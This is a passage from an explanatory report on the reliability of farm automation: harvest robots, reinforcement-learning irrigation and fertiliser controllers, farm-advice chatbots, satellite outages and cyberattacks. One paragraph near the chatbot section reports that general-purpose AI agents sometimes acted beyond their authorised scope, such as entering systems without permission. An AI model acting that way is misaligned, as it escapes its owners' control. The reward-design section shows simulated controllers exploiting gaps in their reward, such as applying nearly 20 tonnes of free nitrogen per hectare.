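Bell's second robot had a smaller hand that could reach around branches. In a check of 213 fruit, the new hand could get into position to pick 81%, compared with 66% for the original hand. In the final orchard test, the whole system picked 60 fruit and failed on 14. Four of those failures involved hitting a neighbouring fruit.

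Newer robots have higher success rates, though the rates measure different things. *CLASP* (2026) reports that a blueberry robot succeeded in 23 of 25 field attempts, or 92%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 99%. A person drove the robot between picking positions by remote control.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In two Washington orchards in October 2025, the robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts. That may understate the share of targeted apples it eventually picked, since it could try again after a failure. But the figure excludes apples so well hidden that the robot never reached for them, as well as stops where the team was still calibrating or tuning the system. A person drove the tractor and adjusted the platform at each stop.

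Some damage shows only after the fruit leaves the field. Zhu and colleagues stored apples of one variety for a month before inspecting them. They found punctures in 11.8% of the robot-picked apples at the faster arm setting and 19.1% at the slower one, compared with 6.5% of hand-picked apples. Bruising affected 2.4% at the faster setting and 4.9% at the slower one, compared with 1.3% of hand-picked apples. The conveyors caused some of the punctures, since 10.4% of apples that people picked and then sent through the same handling system also had them.

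Apples inspected immediately after picking did better, with 91.2% of the robot-picked Michigan fruit keeping the highest US grade. Those were different varieties from the stored apples, so the two inspections don't show how much damage developed in storage. They do show that a good grade on picking day doesn't guarantee the fruit's condition after cold storage. Each storage group had fewer than 200 apples, so even the difference between the two arm speeds may be due to chance.

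Tests of a tomato gripper show delayed damage more clearly, because its developers inspected the fruit twice. In *ANGEL* (2025), none of the tomatoes had visible damage at harvest, so a camera at the picking site would have detected nothing, but up to 9% had bruises five days later. The bruises were only 2 to 4 millimetres long and did not lead to mould or decay. The study had no hand-picked group for comparison, and hand-picking might also have bruised some tomatoes.

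Bell explains that a stem left on a picked kiwifruit can puncture others in the storage bin, and that damaged fruit can rot and affect its neighbours. A packhouse can remove the bad fruit, but by then the robot may have picked for weeks with the same badly adjusted hand.

### Which errors last longest and which can be undone

The table ranks the errors from the shortest likely delay to the longest. The delays are estimates for a farm where nobody watches the work continuously, and a good sensor or an early inspection would shorten some of them.

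| Error | Likely delay before someone notices | Can the farmer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked row with a working seed sensor | Minutes | Yes, by clearing the tube and sowing the gap |
| Fruit left on the plant | Hours | Yes, if someone picks it in time |
| Dropped fruit | Hours | No |
| Spray drift onto a neighbour's crop | Days | No |
| Blocked row without a sensor | One to two weeks | Partly, by resowing late |
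| Bruised or punctured fruit | Days to a month | No, only by sorting it out |
| Wrong sowing depth | Weeks | Rarely in the same season |
| Missed weeds that set seed | Weeks for the weeds, a year or more for the seed | Slowly, and perhaps not if resistance spreads |
| Compaction below the topsoil | A season or more | Slowly, if at all |

Checking the tractor every four hours helps mainly with errors near the top of the table. A visitor can see a stopped machine or fruit on the ground, but not weeds that will emerge next year. For errors that take longer to appear, the farmer has to plan an inspection before the work starts, such as digging up seed in every row during the first hour, counting undyed weeds after the first spraying pass or keeping a crate of robot-picked apples for a month. The farmer also has to inspect early enough to stop the machine from repeating the error across the rest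 of the farm.

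## Simulations and tests of systems that decide on water, fertiliser and pesticide

When a decision system orders too much fertiliser, the crop can still grow well while the surplus washes into the groundwater, so the error can be harder to notice than the bare strip left by a blocked planter row. Field trials of such decisions are slow because a rule can be tested only once a season in each field. The greenhouse teams at Wageningen could practise on a real lettuce crop, but researchers working on open fields have mostly tested their software on simulated crops. Tests of language models that give farm advice are mainly sets of questions.

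### How a controller learns in a simulated field

The irrigation controller described at the start follows a rule that a person wrote. A learned controller develops its rule through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. Training one on a real farm would take thousands of seasons, and the early attempts would kill crops, so researchers use simulators that calculate a crop's daily growth from the light, water and nutrients it gets.

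Researchers often use gym-DSSAT to simulate maize, and *CropGym* (2021) simulates winter wheat. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) covers 23 annual crops and two perennial ones. It simulates a maize season in about a third of a second, so 6,000 seasons take a little over half an hour, plus the time the controller needs to learn from them.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained controllers on simulated maize in Florida and in Zaragoza, Spain. Each day, the controller received 28 variables describing the field, including temperature, rain, soil water and the crop's growth stage. It then chose to apply 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 mm of water. The simulator calculated the next day's state and subtracted the cost of the water and nitrogen from the reward.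 At harvest it added the value of the maize and started a new season.

Water and nitrogen cost money immediately, but the income comes months later, so a controller can get stuck applying neither. This happened to every version that Tao and colleagues trained with only the 12 variables that a farmer could easily observe or measure.

Researchers trained one controller using 28 variables, then trained a second to copy its actions using only 12. In a Florida simulation, the copy earned $1,408 a hectare, against $1,425 for the original. A copy can also exceed safety limits that the original kept to. Solow and colleagues trained a controller that never exceeded its fertiliser and water limits on barley. When they copied it using three methods, one of the copies exceeded those limits on an average of 4.5 days a season.

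Readings from previous days can make up for missing variables. In *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained nitrogen controllers for maize in Iowa. A controller that received ten variables for the current day applied 560 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Another, which received the same variables for the last five days, applied 180 kg and produced almost exactly the same yield.

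### What the reward leaves out

Tao and colleagues used a reward with four parts: crop value, water cost, nitrogen cost and a penalty on leaching. Leaching happens when water carries nitrate, a soluble form of nitrogen, below the roots, from where it can pollute rivers and groundwater. With their prices for Florida, the season's reward in dollars per hectare is:

reward = 0.158 × yield − 1.1 × water − 0.79 × nitrogen − p × nitrate leached

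Water is in millimetres and the other quantities are in kilograms per hectare. The weight p sets how much each leached kilogram counts.

When p, the penalty per kilogram of leached nitrate, is zero, leaching does not change the reward. The controller trained on profit alone grew 10,852 kg of maize with 120 mm of water and 200 kg of nitrogen. Its reward was $1,425, which is $1,715 for the maize minus $132 for the water and $158 for the nitrogen. It leached 36 kg of nitrate, but the reward would have been the same if that season had leached 213 kg. With p at $5, the reward would be $1,245 for 36 kg of leaching and $360 for 213 kg.

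The price of nitrogen still discourages some waste. At these prices, one more kilogram of nitrogen must add 5 kg of maize to pay for itself (0.79 ÷ 0.158). If half of it leaches and p is 5, it must add about 21 kg.

Tao and colleagues changed the prices to see how the controllers would respond. The table gives their Florida results per hectare.

| How the decisions were made | Nitrogen applied | Irrigation | Nitrate leached | Maize yield |
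|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production guide for Florida farmers | 360 kg | 394 mm | 213 kg | 10,772 kg |
| Controller trained on profit | 200 kg | 120 mm | 36 kg | 10,852 kg |
| Controller trained with free water | 200 kg | 732 mm | 59 kg | 11,244 kg |
| Controller trained with free nitrogen | 19,920 kg | 108 mm | 6,205 kg | 10,865 kg |
| Controller trained with a leaching penalty | 200 kg | 138 mm | 39 kg | 10,926 kg |

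When the reward included no nitrogen cost or leaching penalty, the controller applied nearly 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare, equivalent to applying the largest dose on about 125 days. It grew 13 kg more maize than the controller trained on profit. A farmer would have stopped within days, but the reward did not penalise the extra nitrogen. Free water is more realistic, since a farmer with a well may pay only for pumping. The controller trained with free water used six times as much water as the profit-trained one and grew 3.6% more maize.

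In the last row, the penalty did not reduce leaching, which was 39 kg with it and 36 kg without it. The difference could be chance, because the team evaluated one trained controller for each reward. Paying for water and nitrogen had probably already removed most of the waste.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for leaching more widely, from nothing to 50 times the price of nitrogen. The controller applied the same total amount of nitrogen but moved applications away from rainy days, and leaching fell. There was little leaching to reduce, though. At the team's usual penalty of five times the nitrogen price, the simulated field leached 0.12 kg per hectare, which took about 23 cents off a reward of $584. A penalty matters much more where rain or heavy irrigation washes through sandy soil.

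A large penalty during training doesn't guarantee that a controller will stay within a limit. Solow and colleagues subtracted 10,000 points from their controller's score when fertiliser ran off a simulated potato field. After training, the controller still caused some runoff even when given the daily rainfall and the amount of fertiliser on the surface, and it did worse without them. A rule that must always hold, such as no fertiliser before heavy rain, therefore belongs in separate software that can block the controller's orders.

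### Whether software pollutes more than farmers do

Critics of farm AI warn that software optimised for yield could repeat the damage of earlier farm technology, which raised harvests but also contributed to pollution, new pest problems and the loss of biodiversity. They argue that people broadly know about these risks but will find them hard to avoid if AI intensifies farming further and yield comes before the health of the land. Some research does put yield first. *NDRL* (2025) trains a controller for water and nitrogen on cotton, using a reward based on yield minus penalties based on stress. The default reward in WOFOSTGym is also based on yield.

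But human growers pursue yield too, and in Tao and colleagues' simulations their practices did more harm. Following the production guide for Florida farmers leached 213 kg of nitrate per hectare, six times as much as a controller trained only to maximise profit. In Zaragoza, maize farmers' usual practice, taken from survey data, used 752 mm of water and yielded 10,990 kg per hectare. The profit-trained controller used 330 mm, yielded 10,477 kg and earned 55% more. It produced less maize because the extra water would have cost more than the extra maize was worth.

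These comparisons favour the software somewhat, because it was trained on the simulator used to score it, while the farmers had no practice on it. They still show that the harm depends on the prices and penalties in the reward, which people choose. With a language model, people may be able to change the goal after training. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to manage simulated crops from a written description of the field, the available actions and the goal. A version trained only on yield also did better than the untrained model when the written goal was profit, careful use of water or careful use of nutrients.

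A simulator calculates leaching every day, so it is easy to penalise a controller for leaching during training. Tao and colleagues point out that farmers can't readily measure leaching with the instruments they have. A controller trained with the penalty may manage a real farm in the ways that reduced leaching in the simulator, but nobody finds out whether they work in that farm's soil.

A farmer could instead track the nitrogen surplus, which is the nitrogen applied minus the nitrogen removed in the grain. If maize grain is about 1.3% nitrogen, the surplus is 59 kg per hectare (200 − 141) under the profit-trained Florida controller and 220 kg (360 − 140) under the farmers' guide. The two rank in the same order on simulated leaching. The surplus doesn't show whether the nitrogen leached, escaped into the air or stayed in the soil, but a farmer can calculate the surplus from fertiliser receipts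 and the weight of the harvest.

The critics' argument is stronger for harms that nobody measures or simulates. None of the 28 variables in gym-DSSAT describes insects, weeds or soil life, so the reward cannot be weighted to protect them.

### Weather and fields unlike the training

Wang and colleagues trained a nitrogen controller on Iowa's 1999 weather, then tested it under altered weather without retraining it. They compared it with a controller retrained for each change and with an expert rule supplied with the simulator. The table gives maize yields in kg per hectare, with the nitrogen applied in brackets.

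| Change from 1999 | Trained on 1999 only | Retrained for the change | Expert rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,243 (180) | 9,243 (180) | 9,247 (224) |
| 20% less rain | 8,652 (180) | 8,930 (160) | 9,108 (224) |
| 50% less rain | 7,164 (180) | 7,350 (130) | 7,604 (224) |
| 80% less rain | 2,406 (180) | 4,360 (100) | 4,025 (224) |
| 5°C hotter | 4,901 (250) | 4,873 (60) | 4,901 (224) |

The team concludes that the 1999 controller copes with small changes and needs retraining for extreme ones. The dry-weather figures are less reassuring. With only 20% less rain, the expert rule grew 456 kg more maize than the 1999 controller and, at the study's prices, earned about $15 more per hectare after the cost of the extra nitrogen. In normal weather, the 1999 controller had earned more.

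In the hottest case, the 1999 controller responded to a failing crop by applying more nitrogen than in a normal year. It used 190 kg more nitrogen than the retrained controller and gained 28 kg of maize.

Retraining is also less practical than the table suggests. The retrained controller had trained on the same dry season thousands of times before the test. A farmer in a real drought doesn't know in May how little rain will fall by August, so can't train a controller on that exact season in advance. The farmer could instead train one on many kinds of weather, or set a rule that returns decisions to a person when rainfall drops below the lowest level in the training data.

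Gui and colleagues tested the first of these problems on chickpeas and potatoes. They trained models on normal seasons and tested them on drought, wet, hot and cold ones. Their language model beat a conventional neural network in all four. With normal seasons included, its lead was equivalent to 1.2 to 3.5 tonnes of crop per hectare. When they trained the conventional network on several crops, it did worse on average than applying no water or fertiliser, even on the crops it was trained on.

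A simple schedule can also outperform a learned controller. Solow and colleagues' learned controllers clearly outperformed regular doses of nitrogen and water on wheat, but did worse than such a schedule on jujube, a fruit tree that the researchers simulated for three seasons.

Researchers have studied differences between soils less than differences in weather. Wang and colleagues used the 1999 soil data for every year. Gui and colleagues came closer to testing soil differences by moving their language model between three maize simulators with different crop and soil equations. In four of the six moves, the model trained in one simulator did worse in the next than it would have without that training. The moves also changed the variables, units and available actions, so the soil and crop equations may not be the main cause. But a real farm will also differ from the simulator in several ways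 at once.

Gui and colleagues say that nobody should use their controllers to schedule planting, water or fertiliser without local agronomic review and field validation. Solow and colleagues also advise caution in moving from their simulator to a field. The simulated Iowa yield was a decent match, about 6% below the real average for 1999. That doesn't show that the leaching estimates are accurate, and the team had no field measurements to check them against.

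### A soil probe that reads too dry

A controller's decision can be sound given its sensor reading even when that reading is wrong. For irrigation, the most important reading is often soil moisture. Ding's *DRLIC*, for example, describes a learned controller that uses current soil moisture to decide how much to water.

Errors in soil-moisture readings appear to have little effect in simulations. When Tao and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 percentage points to their Florida controller's soil-moisture readings, its profit fell by only 0.2%. Random temperature errors of up to 2°C cut profit from $1,408 to $1,136, a fall of 19%, although the paper gives it as 13.9%. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with losses of 0.8% from soil-moisture errors and 11.9% from temperature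 errors. It is weak support because it contains mistakes, such as giving three failed runs out of five as 23%.

Random errors largely cancel out, since a reading that is too dry one day may be too wet the next, but a faulty or badly calibrated probe can be wrong in the same direction every day.

Suppose a probe reads 3 percentage points too dry, so that soil containing 25% water by volume appears to contain 22%. Over a root zone 600 mm deep, the missing water seems to be:

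0.03 × 600 mm = 18 mm

The controller orders 18 mm too much water. One millimetre on a hectare is 10 m³, so the surplus on 50 hectares is 18 × 10 × 50 = 9,000 m³.

The surplus can recur with every watering. In the earlier irrigation example, the controller refills the soil when the shortfall reaches 40 mm, and the crop uses 6 mm a day. With the faulty probe, the controller waters when the true shortfall is only 22 mm, but still applies 40 mm. The soil can't hold the other 18 mm, which drains away. After a day or two the soil is full, but the probe still shows a shortfall of 18 mm, so the cycle repeats. Without rain, the field gets 40 mm every 3.7 days instead of every 6.7 days, which is 82% more water than it needs and wastes 90,000 m³ over ten waterings.

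If each cubic metre that drains away carries 20 grams of nitrogen, every watering also washes out 3.6 kg per hectare. A leaching penalty used in training would not prevent this, because the readings indicate that the soil has room for the water. A controller set to leave the soil slightly short of full would do less damage, since the first 18 mm would stay in the root zone and the error would not repeat in the same way.

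A flow meter would not catch the fault, because the valve delivers exactly the amount the controller set. A second probe might catch it, but soil moisture varies across a field, so a difference of 3 points between two places can look normal. Two probes from the same batch may also have the same calibration error.

The best automatic check is to compare the probe with the water balance. If rain, irrigation and crop use imply a shortfall of 22 mm and the probe shows 40 mm, the software should flag the probe for inspection. It can also check the probe after heavy rain, once the surplus has drained. The reading should then return to the known value for full soil, but this probe would stop 3 points below it every time. A probe placed beneath the roots would show water arriving after each irrigation.

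To confirm the fault, someone can take a soil sample of known volume near the probe, weigh it, dry it in an oven and weigh it again. In the meantime, a weekly cap on irrigation would limit the damage. The crop uses 42 mm a week and the faulty controller orders about 76 mm, so a cap of 50 mm would stop the controller within the first week.

These checks cost money, which gives a farmer or a controller a reason to skip them. *To Measure or Not* (2025) simulates that choice by charging a simulated farm's controller for measurements. Skipping measurements can cost more than it saves. When Gui and colleagues removed four variables that showed whether a crop needed more water or nutrients, their language model scored 0.9, compared with 4.4 to 5.4 in the other versions of the test. A score of 0 means applying nothing, and 1 matches a simple set of written farming rules.

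### Language models that give farm advice

A farmer may follow a chatbot's pesticide recommendation, and a developer could connect the chatbot to a sprayer. Recent tests suggest that missing information is a much more common problem than dangerous doses.

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) measures the share of facts in an expert answer that a model includes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, included 28.5%, which rose to 51.1% after extra training on farm advice. Some omissions may be harmless, but a missing fact could be the number of days a farmer must wait between spraying and harvest.

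On 200 pesticide questions, the retrained system contradicted the expert facts 1.4% of the time, less often than the untrained models did. Serious dosage errors, meaning more than twice the recommended rate, occurred in at most two cases. Two in 200 would be 1%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. At 1%, a service that answers 100,000 pesticide questions a year would make 1,000 such errors. The paper calls these results preliminary. Newer models may do better, but comparable dosage-error rates for them are hard to find.

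*Pezego-HITL* (2026) tests an advice system for Ghana on 1,240 simulated questions. At first, 83% of the answers complied with the system's policy rules. Adding an automatic step that criticises and corrects each draft raised this to 89%, which leaves about 136 answers that broke a rule, though not all of them would be dangerous. Some of the scores may also be wrong because another language model did the scoring, although the team had first calibrated it on 135 reports rated by people.

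Simulated questions are probably easier than real ones, since a farmer may use a local name for a pest or forget to mention the crop. *KrishokChat* (2026), a test in Bengali built from 284 government publications, therefore adds 1,000 questions from real farmers. It also tests whether a model refuses an unsafe request or asks for missing details. This is worth measuring because the right dose often depends on something the farmer hasn't said.

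A farmer who reads the system's advice can still catch a double dose by checking the product label. Under full delegation nobody looks at the label, so the sprayer needs its own table of legal maximum rates and must reject any order above them. This would stop a double dose, but not the wrong product applied at a legal rate.

In 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators also found that general-purpose agents sometimes act beyond their authorised scope, for example by entering computer systems without permission. This matters much more for a language-model agent with the passwords to a farm's email, supplier accounts and irrigation system than for a controller that can only choose among 25 combinations of water and nitrogen, to which it hardly applies. Findings from other kinds of work can't show how often it would happen on a farm. A farmer shouldn't rely on written instructions to restrain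 such an agent. It is safer to withhold passwords it doesn't need, cap its spending and set the maximum watering time in the valve controller, where the agent can't change it. The watering limit would also reduce the damage if an outsider tampered with the agent.

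## Outages and cyberattacks that affected many farms at once

Thousands of farms use the same satellites, mobile networks and equipment manufacturers' servers, so a single fault can stop or misdirect machines in several states or countries on the same day. A badly calibrated soil probe, by contrast, causes overwatering on only one farm.

### One fault on a thousand farms

Suppose 1,000 farms each have a 1% chance each day of losing that day's work to a fault. On average, ten farms stop per day, whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, the number rarely goes above 20. If the only possible fault is one that all the farms share, all 1,000 stop together on about one day in 100.

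A fault that stops many farms at once does more damage than isolated breakdowns because neighbours and dealers can no longer provide enough help. In a district with 1,000 farms and 20 technicians, if ten farms break down, neighbours can lend planters and the dealer can send a technician. If all 1,000 stop, each technician has 50 farms to visit. A shared fault is also easy to miss beforehand. If it had a 1% chance of occurring each day, a maker that monitored the fleet for 60 days would have a 55% chance of never seeing it (0.99⁶⁰).

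Most real risks combine faults on individual farms with faults that all farms share. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a 1% chance of stopping on a given day, and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared fault. About nine farms would stop on an ordinary day, and all of them would stop together roughly once in 1,000 days. Better parts on each tractor would reduce the individual stoppages but not the chance of a shared fault.

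A backup doesn't help if the same fault disables it. Pottinger's driverless planter in Kentucky can receive its positioning corrections through Starlink when the mobile network fails. But the corrections are useless if the tractor can't receive signals from the positioning satellites.

### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years reached Earth while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. Charged particles made the upper atmosphere above the corn belt uneven, according to *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025). Satellite signals passing through it fluctuated until some receivers lost them. RTK positioning cancels only the error that the tractor shares with a fixed receiver, so it works poorly when their signals pass through different patches of disturbed atmosphere.

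Farmers in North Dakota reported the first problems at about 3 p.m., and reports later came from as far south as Georgia. Farms typically lost usable guidance for about four hours, and effects lingered over the next two days. But MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) describes an outage of a couple of days in the Dakotas and northern Minnesota.

Some guided tractors veered off course, jolted and froze, according to *How the sun threatens your nuts*. Farmers who kept planting risked crooked rows, and they lost the automatic shut-offs that keep a planter from sowing the same ground twice. Michelle O'Connor, a Minnesota corn farmer, told MPR News that her John Deere has no switch for planting manually. Many farmers suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends. Forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm but didn't know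 it would affect farms.

Nobody measured the resulting loss of corn directly. Griffin and colleagues calculated it for a typical farm in each state:

loss = acres planted per hour × hours lost × bushels lost per acre × price

A 16-row planter sows 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage delays 84.8 acres. The farmer may sow that field the next morning, but that delays every later field, and the last ones are planted too late. In the worst case for Illinois, the delay cuts a 203-bushel yield by 24%, or 48.7 bushels an acre. At $4 a bushel, the farm loses about $16,500.

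The team then multiplied the loss per farm by the number of farms affected. The table gives some of the resulting totals for 12 Midwestern states.

| Share of satellite-guided farms affected | Planter | Delay to the last fields | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12-row | One week | $70 million |
| 25% | 16-row | Three weeks | $565 million |
| 75% | 16-row | One week | $282 million |
| 75% | 16-row | Three weeks | $1,695 million |

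The highest total is 24 times the lowest because it assumes a longer delay, more farms using the more vulnerable correction signals, and a larger planter. A three-week delay costs six times as much as a one-week delay. The team didn't know how many farms used those signals, so it tried both 25% and 75%, a threefold difference. The larger planter sows a third more land per hour.

A rough check suggests that the highest estimate is much too high. In the week of the storm, Illinois farmers planted about 1.1 million acres of corn, taking planting from 32% to 42% complete. The highest estimate implies that the outage prevented them from planting another 1.5 million acres in four hours. One likely reason is that the method starts from all farms with satellite guidance, whether or not they had corn to plant that afternoon.

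Griffin's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*, written for farmdoc daily soon after the storm, also cites a smaller loss. An older model calculated that losing half a day in late April cost a farm $2,684 under 2011 conditions. Prices have risen since then and the storm came later in the season, but the gap between that figure and $16,500 shows how much the estimated loss depends on the assumed delay.

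Farm Progress reported losses of $500 million, and MPR News reported more than $1 billion. Both figures appear to come from Griffin's work rather than from independent estimates. Even the highest total is less than five bushels for each acre of corn planted in the country, which is small compared with the national harvest. If 25% of guided farms were affected and the delay lasted three weeks, the loss would be one or two bushels an acre. Griffin and colleagues call that negligible, although a loss of $16,500 is serious for a single farm.

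Some farmers can plant without satellites because they still use mechanical row markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the next pass. Comparing their harvests after the storm with those of neighbours who lost guidance would replace most of the assumptions with measurements, but a published comparison is hard to find.

Since 2000, geomagnetic storms in the two most severe classes have hit on only six days at peak corn-planting time. Four were in 2005, when satellite guidance covered less than a fifth of planted land, and the other two were in May 2024.

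Forecasts of poor satellite signals would prevent only part of the loss, since most farms already plant as fast as they can at that time of year. A live alert would at least save farmers from searching a working tractor for a fault. Peanut growers could make better use of a forecast, because digging peanuts without satellite guidance loses about 11% of the crop, according to Griffin's slides on AgManager.info. A grower who expects the signal back the next day may do better to wait.

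### Satellite jamming around the Baltic

Unlike a solar storm, interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic has lasted for years. ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* distinguishes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal with noise, from spoofing, which gives the receiver a false position. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), from the Finnish communications regulator Traficom, traces the interference in Finland to Russian territory and links it to Russia's protection of its own critical sites. Traficom also detected spoofing that spring. Two more large waves of jamming hit northern Europe in November. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports differing views on whether a ship caused the one over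 Stockholm.

Most of the high figures for GPS interference come from aircraft. In 2025, interference affected up to 85% of flights in Estonian airspace, according to The Gaze's *Baltic States Urge Action After Sharp Rise in Russian GPS Interference*. A tractor is much less exposed than an aircraft at 10 kilometres, because terrain, trees and buildings weaken the interfering signal. Traficom says that disruption doesn't typically occur at ground level in Finland, except very close to the eastern border and on the coast of the eastern Gulf of Finland.

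Agriland's *Finnish farmers and foresters suffer GPS disruption*, from January 2025, says that the Finnish farmers' union was receiving many complaints about tractor guidance failing in southeastern Finland, and that some land had gone uncultivated. It doesn't say how many farms or hectares were affected. The complaints are consistent with the regulator's account, since the southeast borders Russia, but they don't show that farms across Finland have the same problem.

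Poland has better measurements of how often interference occurs. 24 Канал's *Дрони падають, кораблі сліпнуть* reports that the country's telecommunications institute recorded large-scale disruption on about 70% of days in May and June 2026. A separate company's stations in Pomerania, on the Baltic coast, recorded almost 90 hours of disruption in July, or 12% of the month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a day with only an hour of jamming counts as a disrupted day. The number of interruptions may matter more to a farmer than the total hours. Three hours of disruption stops a tractor once if it comes as a single outage, but could stop it 36 times if it comes in five-minute outages, and someone may have to restart it each time.

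Jamming usually makes the loss of position obvious. Spoofing is more dangerous for a driverless machine because a geofence depends on the position the receiver calculates. If that position is wrong by 30 metres, a tractor can drive 30 metres beyond the edge of the field while its log shows it inside. The perception system may still stop it at a hedge or for a person, but might not detect that it has entered a neighbour's young wheat, which looks much like the farmer's own.

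Lithuania's communications regulator has warned of a similar problem with robot lawnmowers that use RTK satellite positioning. In Kurier Wileński's *Bunt maszyn. Kosiarki uciekają z posiadłości* (2026), the regulator says that interference can make a mower lose its virtual boundary, stop or set off in a random direction, and that farm machines with automatic steering have the same weakness. The article gives no count of farm machines that have left their fields.

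In a 2026 survey of Ukrainian farms that work almost 7% of the country's farmland, 89% named jamming and GPS failures as the main obstacle to precision farming, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українські аграрії називають РЕБ головним викликом точного землеробства*. The farms have kept the technology but now look for equipment that can work through an unstable signal or recover quickly. The survey doesn't show how much crop they lost.

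Poland, Estonia, Finland and Latvia have begun to treat GPS interference as something a farmer can't prevent. In October 2026, they proposed that the EU take it into account before penalising farmers who miss subsidy conditions, according to UA.News' *Poland, EU states seek GPS interference rule in force majeure cases*.

### Lost data links and failed makers

Between Lappeenranta and Vaalimaa, near Finland's eastern border, radio interference also causes dropped calls and failed connections on mobile networks. Traficom says this used to happen mainly at night but may now happen during the day as well. A driverless tractor there could lose its position and its link to the farmer at the same time, so it could not alert them. A hazard analysis that assumed the satellite receiver and mobile modem fail independently because they are separate parts would greatly underestimate this risk.

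When a manufacturer's cloud service fails, the effect on a farm depends on where the software runs. A tractor that stores its map and route on board can finish its pass, but one that fetches each job from a server will stop when its current job ends. An irrigation controller may keep watering according to yesterday's forecast, which is harmless for a day in dry weather but wasteful if heavy rain is now due. Measurements of how cloud outages have affected farms are hard to find, so estimates of this risk are mostly guesswork.

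A manufacturer can also go out of business. Monarch Tractor, a Californian company, sold electric tractors that worked with or without a driver. According to a timeline on the repair site iFixit, the contractor that built them stopped after selling its factory in August 2025. A court filing in January 2026 showed that Monarch had handed over its assets to pay creditors, and by April it had laid off nearly all its staff. *Monarch Tractor changes business model* (Flammini, 2026) reports that the company announced it would no longer make tractors.

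Monarch co-founder Praveen Penmetsa says in AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’* that the company had put more than 500 machines into use and that customers had run them for over 130,000 hours, an average of about 260 hours each. He concedes that some customers became hard to support as money ran short. Monarch sold its core technology to a large equipment manufacturer, reportedly Caterpillar, but a company that buys technology doesn't necessarily take on repairs of tractors already sold.

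In July 2026, someone who wanted to keep Monarch tractors running was still asking for service documents on iFixit (2026). It is unclear how many of the tractors still drive themselves. They have a seat and a steering wheel, so an owner who loses the autonomous functions may still be able to drive the tractor manually. A machine with no place for a driver would be worth much less without its software.

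Farmers can also depend heavily on the manufacturer operating normally. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) describes a claim that John Deere made most repairs nearly impossible for owners by giving only dealers access to the necessary software. Deere settled, which doesn't establish whether the claim was true. But when a fault affects a whole district, all the repairs that require a dealer have to wait in the same queue.

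### Attacks on food companies and farm equipment

The best-documented attacks hit companies that serve farms, not machines in fields. Many used ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until they pay. In 2021, an attack crippled JBS meat plants that produce almost a quarter of US beef, and the company paid $11 million, according to D’Agostino (2022). A few months later, attackers demanded $5.9 million from New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business whose network manages feeding schedules for millions of animals.

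The FBI warned in April 2022 that criminals were timing ransomware attacks for planting and harvest, when victims have the strongest reason to pay quickly. This timing makes an attack worse than a random fault. If planting takes 20 days a year, a random one-day outage has about a 5% chance of falling in that period, while an attacker can deliberately choose one of those days.

In 2026, attackers disrupted refrigeration systems in supermarkets across Europe. Irrigation, like refrigeration, relies on ageing control equipment connected to the internet. *After the freezer hacks* (Morrison, 2026) reports that experts think a single incident is unlikely to cause food shortages, but see a greater danger in attacks on technology that many farms share or attacks at critical times of year.

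In April 2023, attackers disabled automatic irrigation controllers on farms in Israel, according to press reports at the time. Farmers who had already turned off remote access and switched to manual watering avoided the problem. The reports didn't describe attackers changing the amount of water.

Security researchers have also found flaws in farm-equipment platforms before criminals were known to use them. In 2021, a researcher who goes by the name Sick Codes reported flaws in John Deere's online systems that exposed information about equipment owners. The following year, he took control of the software on a Deere tractor display with physical access to it. Neither finding showed that an outsider could drive a fleet of tractors remotely.

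In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and combines from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, where the machines reportedly wouldn't start because the sellers had locked them remotely. The lock worked as intended against theft, but an intruder, a dishonest employee or a government that gained access to the same function could lock legitimate owners' machines in the middle of harvest.

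### Harm from stopping and harm from wrong action

Nearly all the harm observed so far came from machines or businesses that stopped. How much harm a stoppage does depends on how long the work can wait. The field in the earlier irrigation example can go almost a week between waterings. Potted plants in a hot greenhouse may need water several times a day, and animals need feed. A tractor is usually safe when it stops, but a greenhouse that stops ventilating on a sunny afternoon can lose its crop within hours.

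Farm machines have also acted wrongly by accident. The clearest example is the tractors that veered off course in May 2024, although most had a driver who could take the wheel. Without a driver, the software would have had to detect the fault and stop the tractor.

Confirmed cases of attackers opening a farm's valves or changing its chemical doses are hard to find. Asaf Tzachor, who has studied the risks of AI in farming, counted about 50 attacks on food businesses over two years. He told D'Agostino that none had been catastrophic, perhaps because farms had not yet given machines much autonomy. Criminals seeking a ransom also have little reason to alter a dose, because locking a computer is enough to demand payment.

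Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. A farmer would see a ransom demand on a locked screen, but could mistake 20% too much fertiliser for an ordinary error or not notice it. To detect the change, the farmer would have to compare the dose applied with the dose ordered, using a record that the attacker couldn't also change. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that attackers haven't altered doses than that they haven't stopped machines.

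### Working offline

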